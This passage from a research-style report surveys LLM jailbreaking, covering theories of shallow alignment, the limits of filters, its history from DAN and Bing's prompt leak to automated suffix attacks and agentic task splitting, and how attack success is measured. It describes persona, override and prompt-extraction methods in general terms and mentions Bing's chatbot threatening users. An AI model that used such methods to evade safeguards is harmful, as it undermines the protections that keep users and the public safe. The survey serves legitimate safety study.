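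Training data partly explains the shallowness. People don't naturally write examples in which an answer starts to help and then refuses, and a model that always opens with a refusal seldom produces such a case for the training to penalise. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that there is little to learn from the later words of a refusal, because the base model already predicts them well once the refusal has begun. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal from that token is at most proportional to √(2ε), which shrinks towards zero as the predictions become certain. In the models they measured, the probabilities levelled off nearer to one half, where the bound is too loose to limit the signal. The mechanism is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish how strong it is in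 practice. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the shallowness to the training signal for early tokens, which accumulates because those tokens affect every later prediction.

Qi and colleagues also tried to make the tuning deeper by training Llama-2 on 256 examples that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. The success rate of attacks that supplied the opening of the answer fell from between 42% and 57% to less than 5%, but attacks that used automatically optimised text still worked in almost a fifth of cases. Lyu and colleagues found that an answer can turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal, so protecting more of the opening does not fully solve the problem.

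Shallowness comes from training methods and is not a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with a staged one on three models. The staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety tuning as shallow, trained a model to assess the request explicitly before answering, and the training's effect spread across that assessment.

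Reasoning before answering does not fully solve the problem. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models and found that much of the decision to refuse or answer came before any visible reasoning. A probe on the activations at the first reasoning token could rank a request the model would refuse above one it would answer 84% to 95% of the time. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed the usual response to at most 30% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

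Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision is not necessarily a bad one, since many requests are obviously harmful or harmless. Their results are still hard to reconcile with the gains at OpenAI, though the models and tests differed. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning under attack, while Ri and colleagues mostly tested whether the reasoning changed the decision. Some reasoning models also fail late rather than at the start. In the poorly aligned models that *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examined, the internal signal for refusal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and collapsed in the last few tokens. Better-aligned models showed little or no such drop.

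### Behaviour that training makes rare

Better training may make a harmful behaviour very unlikely without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions some prompt will always bring such a behaviour back. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part:

P = α × P(ill-behaved) + (1 − α) × P(well-behaved)

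Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed anything. A prompt changes the weights. Text that is more typical of the ill-behaved part makes that part more likely to produce the continuation, and enough of it can outweigh a very small α. The theorem puts the sufficient length, in sentences, at

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where β is the least amount by which each sentence distinguishes the two parts, and ε is how closely the model's behaviour must approach that of the ill-behaved part.

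Rarer behaviour needs a longer prompt, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β, which measures how easy a behaviour is to single out, at between 5 and 20. With β at 7, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only about one sentence to the prompt. Fixed safety instructions before the conversation have a larger effect, because they raise the required prompt length roughly in proportion to their own length. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety tuning may undermine its own effect by making a behaviour rarer but easier to single out. They found that β was about five times higher in a tuned Llama 2 than in its pre-trained version.

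The proof assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable as the text gets longer, and that the ill-behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt. It also assumes fixed weights and ignores any filter around the model. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the experiments used models fine-tuned to stand in for them and tested traits such as agreeableness. The theorem concerns the character of single sentences, not the correctness of a long technical answer. It would not apply if α, the weight of the ill-behaved part, were exactly zero, which is an argument for keeping dangerous material out of the pre-training data.

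There is some evidence that old behaviour survives safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models to reason about safety rules, using examples from stronger models. The unsafe answers these models still gave were closer to the original models' output than their safe answers were. Selecting the answer least like the original model's output, out of eight, reduced attack success by about 28% to 35% on three sets of tests. These results fit the idea that part of the original behaviour is left over, though they don't test the theorem.

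### Judging what an output means

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a filter around the model cannot always catch the harmful outputs that training fails to prevent, because it cannot always tell which outputs are harmful. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. By this theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter that had to recognise all malicious code would need such a procedure. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the task remains hard in practice.

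Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a filter allows some outputs and blocks others. Some reversible code turns a blocked output into an allowed one, and a user who knows the code can turn it back. If the filter has to block forbidden content however it is encoded, and can't determine which codes the user knows, then any allowed output might be forbidden content in code, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

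This assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter judges the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result does not cover a filter that also reads the input, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, although judging complicated instructions raises the first problem again. The argument also assumes that the filter must be certain, but a filter that blocks what is probably harmful can still be useful even if it makes some mistakes.

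A more practical difficulty is that a user can ask for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and put them together elsewhere. Each part may have ordinary uses, so a filter that sees only one conversation can classify every part correctly and still miss the whole. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in his robot fiction, where several robots each perform an innocent-looking step in a poisoning. However, the user has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the results, and learns nothing from pieces that are too small.

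### Filters weaker than the model

Filters usually need much less computation than the model they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can make a filter miss harmful prompts. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message quickly so that it takes a set amount of computing time to open. A model with enough time can open the puzzle and follow a harmful instruction inside, but a filter that uses much less computation can't open it or even distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

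The result assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes a filter with no access to the model's internals and a model built to find hidden puzzles and act on them. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, such as a seemingly theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts that let an attacker steal over $60 million in 2016. That precedent is a reason to treat the theorem as a warning, but it doesn't show that any existing chatbot has the weakness.

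Giving the filter more computing power does not always help. A separate theorem covers outputs that no efficient procedure can recognise as harmful from the text, such as a business plan with hidden consequences. These outputs escape even a filter that runs for longer than the model. The theorem is less relevant to answers whose danger a specialist could recognise by reading them.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe with external safeguards alone. Wei and colleagues' call for parity between safety and capability suggests the same. The theorems on prompts don't cover probes, because probes use the model's own activations, but that doesn't prove that probes work.

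### Making jailbreaks expensive

These results don't rule out a guardrail that is too difficult for most attackers to beat. Computer security has long worked on this basis. No program can detect every possible virus, but virus scanners stop many of them, and companies also restrict access, watch for intrusions and repair flaws. Glukhov and colleagues likewise conclude from their proofs that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and use access controls and monitoring, rather than expect a better filter to solve it.

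This reply is persuasive for hosted models, which the developer can keep monitoring and patching. AISI's experts jailbroke both systems they tested for biological misuse, but the later one took hours instead of minutes. A theorem about whether a jailbreak exists doesn't measure that difference in effort. Splitting a task into harmless pieces also requires knowledge that many attackers lack.

However, making jailbreaks harder only helps if each attacker has to put in the effort. Wolf and colleagues' extra sentence takes almost no effort to type, so the hard part is finding the right prompt, and a published universal jailbreak lets everyone else skip the search. The comparison with software also makes defense look somewhat easier than it is. A programmer can often find the faulty lines and replace them, whereas retraining a model against one family of attacks may leave it open to the next,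 as happened with Claude v1.3.

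## How did jailbreaking develop from 2022 to 2026?

Jailbreaking began as a hobby in ChatGPT's first months, when people found jailbreaks by trial and error and posted them for anyone to copy. Academic researchers automated the search in 2023, and companies began inviting and paying outsiders to attack their models. By 2025 a few guardrails were strong enough that experts needed hours to get past them, but simple tricks still worked on many other models.

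### ChatGPT's first weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a day, users had posted several ways around its refusals, most of which put a forbidden request inside a story or gave the chatbot a role to play. On 4 December, *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) presented getting ChatGPT to suggest crimes as a game. The blog Astral Codex Ten described the start of a familiar "cat-and-mouse game" between companies and journalists. It also described how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence, but clever prompts had always got around the training.

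Developers already knew about role-play attacks. Earlier in 2022, Anthropic had paid 324 crowd workers to attack one of its models, and its researchers had separately noticed that asking the model to play a malevolent character worked. ChatGPT had a similar weakness, and far more people were able to exploit it.

A 22-year-old college student, identified only as Walker in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), created the best-known early jailbreak. In December 2022 Walker posted a prompt on Reddit that told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character that did not have to follow the rules. As DAN, the chatbot gave opinions on Hitler and named President Kennedy's killers. Within days the prompt stopped working for some users. Others reworded it until it worked again and posted new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, which went viral in February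 2023, told the chatbot that it would cease to exist if it broke character too often.

The death threat was empty, since users can't switch ChatGPT off. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist, told The Washington Post that the model was only producing the most likely next words, and giving in is a plausible response to such a threat.

Personas like DAN showed that whether a model refused a request could depend on how the user framed it. OpenAI seldom discussed individual fixes, but by December it was updating the model every week. Developers later trained their models against personas, as Anthropic apparently did with Claude v1.3.

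### Bing's hidden instructions

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a start-up founder on leave from Stanford, got it to print its system prompt. The prompt included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and an instruction to keep the name and the rules confidential. A second user obtained the same text a day later. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine, according to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database.

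Reporters called this prompt injection, which fits Willison's wider definition. Liu learned nothing dangerous, but the leak showed developers that telling a model to keep its instructions secret did not guarantee that it would. Liu was sympathetic to the chatbot, pointing out that a person has many cues for judging whether a story is believable, while the model has only the text.

Microsoft soon had a more visible problem when Sydney threatened some users and declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter in a two-hour conversation. The company blamed long sessions and limited them to five turns, later raising the limit to 30. Many ordinary users complained that the limit had made the chatbot useless. Anthropic now publishes its system prompts instead of relying on secrecy.

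### The early community

By spring 2023 jailbreakers had their own websites and newsletters. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Rachel Metz, 2023) profiled Alex Albert, a computer science student who ran a site called Jailbreak Chat. Visitors could submit jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. The wider community included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and professors.

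Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out the main study of this community, *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed closely on which were jailbreaks.

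Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. If few of these were duplicates, under 4% of the accounts supplied nearly a fifth of the collection. The most prolific user posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted their methods from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

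Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three-quarters came from websites, mainly FlowGPT, where users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer the pair as a service, so visitors did not have to copy a prompt. Some Discord users, however, asked others not to share their prompts on public platforms, where developers might notice them. One set of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

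Shen and colleagues sorted jailbreak prompts with similar wording into 131 groups to see how long they lasted. More than 90% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger groups lasted 208 days on average and appeared in about seven sources each. Prompts close to the original DAN circulated from 8 January to 11 October 2023. These figures probably understate how long the earliest jailbreaks lasted, because the collection missed Walker's post from December 2022.

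A prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working, so the researchers also tested 55 prompts from the larger groups. They paired each prompt with each of 390 forbidden questions and ran every pair five times on six models, which made 107,250 trials per model. On a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks got answers 69% of the time on average, and the best one almost always worked. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

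The success rates overstate the danger. The forbidden questions came from OpenAI's usage policy, which at the time covered legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying as well as malware and physical harm. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them without a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks even caused refusals. For example, a chatbot playing a sexual persona refused to write campaign emails that it would otherwise have written.

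OpenAI responded with a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, on which 39 of the 55 jailbreaks worked less than a tenth of the time. Most had therefore lasted months but not a year. However, lightly rewording the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. OpenAI had apparently blocked particular wordings more than the ideas behind them, which helped a community already used to rewording its prompts.

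### Automated search

In July 2023 four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety showed that a program could search for jailbreaks automatically. It looked for a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The string was usually gibberish. The search needed access to a model's inner workings, so the researchers ran it on open-weight models.

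The four researchers had not planned to attack commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, one of them, Zifan Wang, tried a string on ChatGPT while they were discussing their results, and it worked. Strings from their search also worked on Bard and Claude. Keeping a model's weights private therefore did not fully protect it, since an attacker could develop a string on a model with public weights and then try it on others.

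The researchers warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a few days before publishing, and withheld some strings. Cade Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that the companies could block the strings they knew about but had no way to prevent all such attacks. "You can create as many of these attacks as you want," said Zico Kolter, one of the researchers. Computer scientists had tried without success for nearly a decade to stop similar attacks on image recognition.

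Filters that look for improbable text can catch gibberish, so other researchers automated the search for readable jailbreaks. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024, since extended to 2026) describes two such methods. One evolves prompts through many small changes. In the other, a language model writes prompts for the target model and revises them after each refusal. This method often succeeded in fewer than 20 attempts and did not need access to the target's weights. Anthropic later used the same idea to help train its classifiers.

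Hand-written attacks remained useful after automated ones appeared. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) lists eight lessons from testing Microsoft's systems, including that an attacker does not need to compute gradients, the measurements that guided the Carnegie Mellon search. Automation helps testers test more broadly, but people remain crucial.

### Hackers by invitation

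In August 2023, two weeks after the Carnegie Mellon paper, the companies let a crowd attack their models at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The event had White House support, and Alan Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public red teaming of its kind. In two and a half days, 2,244 people held over 17,000 conversations with eight models, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

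Companies took part because their own staff could not match the number or variety of participants. "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale," Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop for *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. The participants included community college students and an 11-year-old who got detailed directions to a volcano that does not exist. A hacker with 20 years of experience in security contests struggled because the task was closer to conning a person than to breaking code. The most successful strategies were asking for role play, asking for a story, and claiming authority on a subject, which people also do for innocent reasons.

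The event was a weaker test of guardrails than its size suggests. Its 21 topics included factual errors and bias, so many of the failures were not jailbreaks, and at least one model had few safeguards. The organisers hid which company had made each model and had agreed not to compare companies in their report. The judges also sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure. When a participant got a model to rank doctors above other professions, some experts thought the model had called some people less valuable than others, while other experts thought it had only described the value of a job.

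In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies building the most advanced systems to red team them and report the results to the government. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the DEF CON organisers, welcomed the order but argued in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that public events bring in a wider range of people than professional teams do.

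The organisers of DEF CON's 2024 event asked participants to document flaws as well as find successful prompts. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants attacked OLMo, an open model, and wrote 200 "flaw reports" on behaviour that went beyond what the model's documentation allowed. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, approved of the new emphasis on process and rigour. A documented flaw is more useful to a developer than a screenshot because someone else can reproduce it and check whether a fix works.

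### Long inputs, many turns and images

The attacks that attracted attention in 2024 exploited features that developers had just added or improved. Models could now take in very long inputs, and Anthropic reported that this made its own and other models vulnerable to an attack it called many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples of harmful answers outweighs the safety training. Wolf and colleagues' theorem had predicted something similar in 2023. Developers can reduce the weakness by checking long inputs before the model receives them.

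Other attacks spread a request over many turns. Peng and colleagues describe conversations that begin harmlessly and escalate gradually, while the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. They showed that a guardrail could pass each message individually and still miss where the conversation was heading. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one response to this problem.

Once chatbots could process images, attackers could also put part of a request in an image. These attacks showed that safety training on text did not fully carry over to images. A text-only filter does not stop them, so developers have to check the image and text together.

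Jailbreakers were also getting past the restrictions on new models quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which handled text, images and audio, on the morning of 13 May 2024. Four hours later, a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter, also known as Pliny the Liberator, posted a text prompt that got around its restrictions. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it.

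### Why people jailbreak

Curiosity was the usual motive at first. Walker wanted to find the limits of ChatGPT and show that its restrictions "aren't necessarily that strict". Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, placed such people in a tradition going back to the "phone phreaks" who explored the telephone network in the 1950s. Some just wanted an answer that the model needlessly refused to give. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Rachel Metz he had used a jailbreak to get a prediction for a college basketball tournament.

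Pliny has a more political aim, which is to let the public know what current models can do. In the interview with VentureBeat, Pliny called guardrails "relatively fruitless endeavors". Pliny argued that removing them would help people use the models for humour, songs and medical or financial analysis, and might even make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Pliny also admitted to intensely disliking being told no and described each new jailbreak as a victory over well-funded researchers.

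Pliny also defended jailbreaking as a public service that lets companies patch flaws before they do serious harm. That defense is in tension with the claim that guardrails are futile, since patching is only worth doing if it works. Pliny said that no company had ever fully patched one of the jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words were enough to revive them, which agrees with what Shen and colleagues found. But in the same 2024 interview, Pliny said that services with strict filters, which could wipe a whole conversation, were among the hardest to break. Guardrails outside the model therefore made jailbreaking harder even for one of the best-known jailbreakers.

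Companies have treated this community as both a nuisance and a source of free labour. OpenAI warned in 2023 that it might suspend or ban users who persistently broke its rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, meanwhile shared one of Albert's posts, said the company was considering a bounty programme, and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing models. By May 2024, Pliny had received many warnings but had not been banned.

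Commercial red teamers do similar work to hobbyists, but a paying client decides what they attack and usually who sees the results. In 2023 Austin Carson, another of the DEF CON organisers, hoped for an industry of people paid to ask models questions that their designers would never think of. Security firms and bounty hunters now do this regularly, and Pliny was taking some paid red-teaming work by 2024.

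The two groups disagree more about secrecy than about money. *Jailbreaking AGI*, a late 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, features Pliny and a collaborator, John V, who help run a Discord community of 40,000 members and a vetted group of 28 hackers called BT6. They had turned down corporate work, and Pliny had declined to enter a $30,000 Anthropic challenge to break its classifiers. They objected to faults in the challenge's interface and judging, and above all to Anthropic's refusal to publish the data. Publishing the data would let independent researchers and smaller developers learn from the attacks. It would also give working jailbreaks to people who could not have found them, which is a good reason to delay publication at least until a fix is ready.

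### Classifiers, AI attackers and agents

In 2025, developers began to put dedicated classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, around their strongest models. This was their most effective defense against jailbreaking. Experts could now need many hours to break the best-defended models on the small set of dangerous subjects that the classifiers covered.

Most models and subjects did not have this protection. In Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (February 2025), hackers still called models "alarmingly easy to attack". In April, the CERT Coordination Center, which issues public warnings about software flaws, released *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The note treated a jailbreak like any other security vulnerability, although it was unusual for the same text to work on several competing companies' products.

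Some of the newer attacks would have been familiar to Walker. The Guardian's *AI's safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds* (2025) reported on research in which verse got past the guardrails. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes work at the Wharton business school suggesting that persuasion tactics that work on people may also work on models. The success of verse is another example of mismatched generalisation. A classifier that judges the answer is a better defence than one trained on styles of question, because useful harmful instructions look much the same however the user asked for them.

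Reasoning models gave attackers another target, because the reasoning a model uses to check a request can also be steered towards accepting it. Peng and colleagues treat attacks on this reasoning as a separate family and count them among the main changes of 2025 and 2026. Developers can respond by training models to reason about their safety rules and by hiding the raw reasoning from users.

The other main change was that AI systems took over more of the attacker's work. The models that rewrote prompts in 2023 followed a fixed routine, whereas newer agents can plan an attack over a whole conversation and change strategy as they go. With these agents, attackers were becoming able to automate the persistence that had once set Pliny and the 28 most active accounts apart from everyone else. Defenders can run the same agents against their own guardrails before release and watch for accounts that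 make a suspicious number of attempts.

Models also became agents with access to tools and to other models, so a jailbreak can lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text. On the podcast, Pliny and John V discussed how one jailbroken model could divide a cyberattack among several others, each of which received only a small task. Pliny had predicted this 11 months before Anthropic disclosed a real attack of that kind using Claude. Glukhov and colleagues described the same problem of harmless-looking pieces in 2023, but now a model does the dividing and reassembling.

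By 2026 a jailbreak could become a government matter, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. *Jailbreaking LLMs*, a survey of research from 2022 to 2025, reports that advanced automated attacks routinely succeeded 90% to 99% of the time on open-weight models, and that attacks without access to a model's internals reached 80% to 94% on proprietary ones. These figures may understate some protections, because much of the research predates the dedicated classifiers and a high average across many kinds of request can hide strong protection against a few. The survey also found that automated judges, which decide whether an attack has worked, agreed only 70% to 93% of the time.

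## When does a jailbreak count as a success?

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which it works. The rate depends on how they run the test as well as on the model and the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and gave them to Llama 2. They judged the answers in three ways, which gave success rates of 92%, 50% and 2%.

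A common formula counts a request as a success if any of the answers to it passes:

attack success rate = (requests with at least one answer the judge accepts) ÷ (requests tested)

Other researchers count answers instead of requests. Suppose a tester sends a model 50 requests, ten times each, and every request gets one harmful answer and nine refusals. The success rate is 100% if one harmful answer is enough for a request to count as a success, but 10% if each answer is counted separately.

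*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not comparable. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tried to make such rates comparable by running 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models under one protocol, with the same 100 requests and three automated judges. The study covered 1,662 combinations, because not every attack or defence suits every model.

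Even under a single protocol, a model's rate of harmful answers can vary widely with how the requests are made. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to 1% of requests when Hong and colleagues made them plainly. The rate averaged 11% across 16 attacks and reached 68% under the most effective one. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 12%, 39% and 94%. A paper that introduces a new attack will naturally report something like the highest figure, and a developer may prefer the lowest.

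### Which requests, and how many attempts

Some sets of forbidden requests make jailbreaks look more effective than they are. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests in the popular AdvBench set asked for bomb-making instructions, so a weakness on that subject counts many times. Other sets included questions that nobody could answer, such as whether the user's unspecified symptoms meant cancer, and questions that GPT-4 readily answered without a jailbreak. An attack gets credit for those answers unless researchers also test the same requests without the jailbreak, as Shen and colleagues did.

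Hong and colleagues chose half of their requests because models often answered them and half because models seldom did. This is a sensible way to test both defences and attacks, but the rates don't describe how a model would respond to typical harmful requests.

A model's answers to the same request vary, so more attempts give an attack more chances to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests once, with no jailbreak, and none succeeded by any of their three ways of judging. When they sent each request 100 times, every request got at least one answer without a standard refusal phrase. A stricter judge accepted at least one answer to half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

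The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, another small open-weight model, an attack that repeatedly reworded the request succeeded 64% of the time, against 32% for one that hid the request in nested fiction. But the rewording attack was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack only one. When both were allowed up to five, the fiction attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewording attack 16%. The new limit also gave the rewording attack fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

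### What counts as an answer

The judge may be a person, a language model or a simple search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". An invented example shows how much the criterion matters. Suppose a jailbreak produces 100 answers, one for each of 100 requests:

| Kind of answer | Number | Not refused | On topic | Correct and usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | No | No | No |
| Gibberish, or an answer to some other question | 35 | Yes | No | No |
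| On topic, but vague or wrong | 35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct and detailed enough to use | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Attack success rate** | **100** | **90%** | **55%** | **20%** |

All three rates are accurate, but only the last estimates how often an attacker gets what they asked for. The first is the easiest to compute, because a program can search for refusal phrases without interpreting the answer.

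The gap between two scoring methods can be wider in practice. Across three models, the translation attack in Nguyen and colleagues' test scored 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, when they only checked for refusal phrases. It scored 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

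A judge that is strict about one attack can be lenient about another. The language model that had rejected nearly all the translations gave the nested-fiction attack a score of 37.3%, while a classifier that Nguyen and colleagues also tried gave it zero. Nobody had checked that language model against human judgements in this setting, so its low score for the translation attack is more convincing where the researchers also read the answers.

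A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it is given the request, and in what form. Hong and colleagues took saved answers from an attack that disguises requests and had one classifier judge them twice. It marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful when given the disguised prompt, depending on which model had helped write the prompts, and 3% to 18% when given the original request. A judge given only the answers marked 27% to 61% as harmful. Hong and colleagues used this last kind of judge for their main results, but they had no human labels to show which was right.

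### StrongREJECT

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure whether a jailbreak produces useful answers. They had tried to reproduce a published finding that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and found the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Their benchmark has 313 requests in six categories that the major developers all prohibit, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Each request has a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour.

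A language model reads each answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal makes the first bracket zero, so the response scores 0. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.5.

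To check the scores, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers produced with 17 jailbreaks, and used the median rating for each answer. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01, and its typical error was 0.08. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark released at about the same time, did almost as well. But a HarmBench classifier's verdicts varied widely in Hong and colleagues' later test, which suggests that a judge's accuracy on one collection of attacks may not carry over to another.

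Most jailbreaks did much worse on StrongREJECT than in the papers that introduced them. Of 37 methods, only two scored above 0.5 on GPT-4o. However, an attacker who could try them all and keep the best answer to each request would have scored 0.95, so the low individual scores don't show that the models were safe.

StrongREJECT can still miss errors in a convincing answer. The raters had the same difficulty, although the easily checked questions made it less serious. If only a specialist could answer a request, both an ordinary person and a language model may be unable to tell a working method from a plausible mistake.

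### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can make a model answer but make its answers worse. Souly and colleagues found signs of this when they applied jailbreaks to a model with no safety tuning, which had no refusals to overcome. The methods that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of this model's answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions whose answers they already knew. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, either by instruction or by fine-tuning. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

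jailbreak tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy of the original model

The second accuracy is measured only on questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a jailbreak does not look more damaging just because it often fails.

The tax, meaning the share of a model's accuracy lost to a jailbreak, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The medium-sized Llama model normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. An attack in which another model rewrote the prompts lowered that by 91%, to about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking and fine-tuning lowered accuracy only slightly, so the loss came from particular attacks and not from jailbreaking itself. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it lowered accuracy.

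The largest losses occurred in models that the researchers had taught to refuse for the experiment. To test a commercial model's own safety tuning, they reworded mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs and gave them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared its answers with those to similar problems about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects, in case strange wording alone caused mistakes. Two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, and the tax reached 26%. This figure is a better guide to real guardrails than the 92%, though it still comes from a test of arithmetic rather than of anything dangerous.

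Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using biology and other science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6, with the most reasoning allowed, lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost about 2% under the strongest automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers. Weaker models often failed because, unlike stronger ones, they could not decode a disguised request.

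Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size in the Llama models. The newer Claude models are far more capable, but the two studies also used different methods. Zhu and colleagues took most of their jailbreaks from experienced red teamers and reported each one's best result from ten ways of asking the question, which is the right choice for estimating what a determined attacker could get. A preliminary test on a longer agentic task found an average loss of 40%, so the jailbreak tax may still matter for work with many steps. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, nevertheless advise developers not to rely on it for protection.

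A model that cannot follow a jailbreak may also look safer than it is. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of Hong and colleagues' requests when they asked plainly, but to 24.8% on average when they used an attack. The attacks had often turned a request the model would have answered into one it could not understand.

### Filters and access

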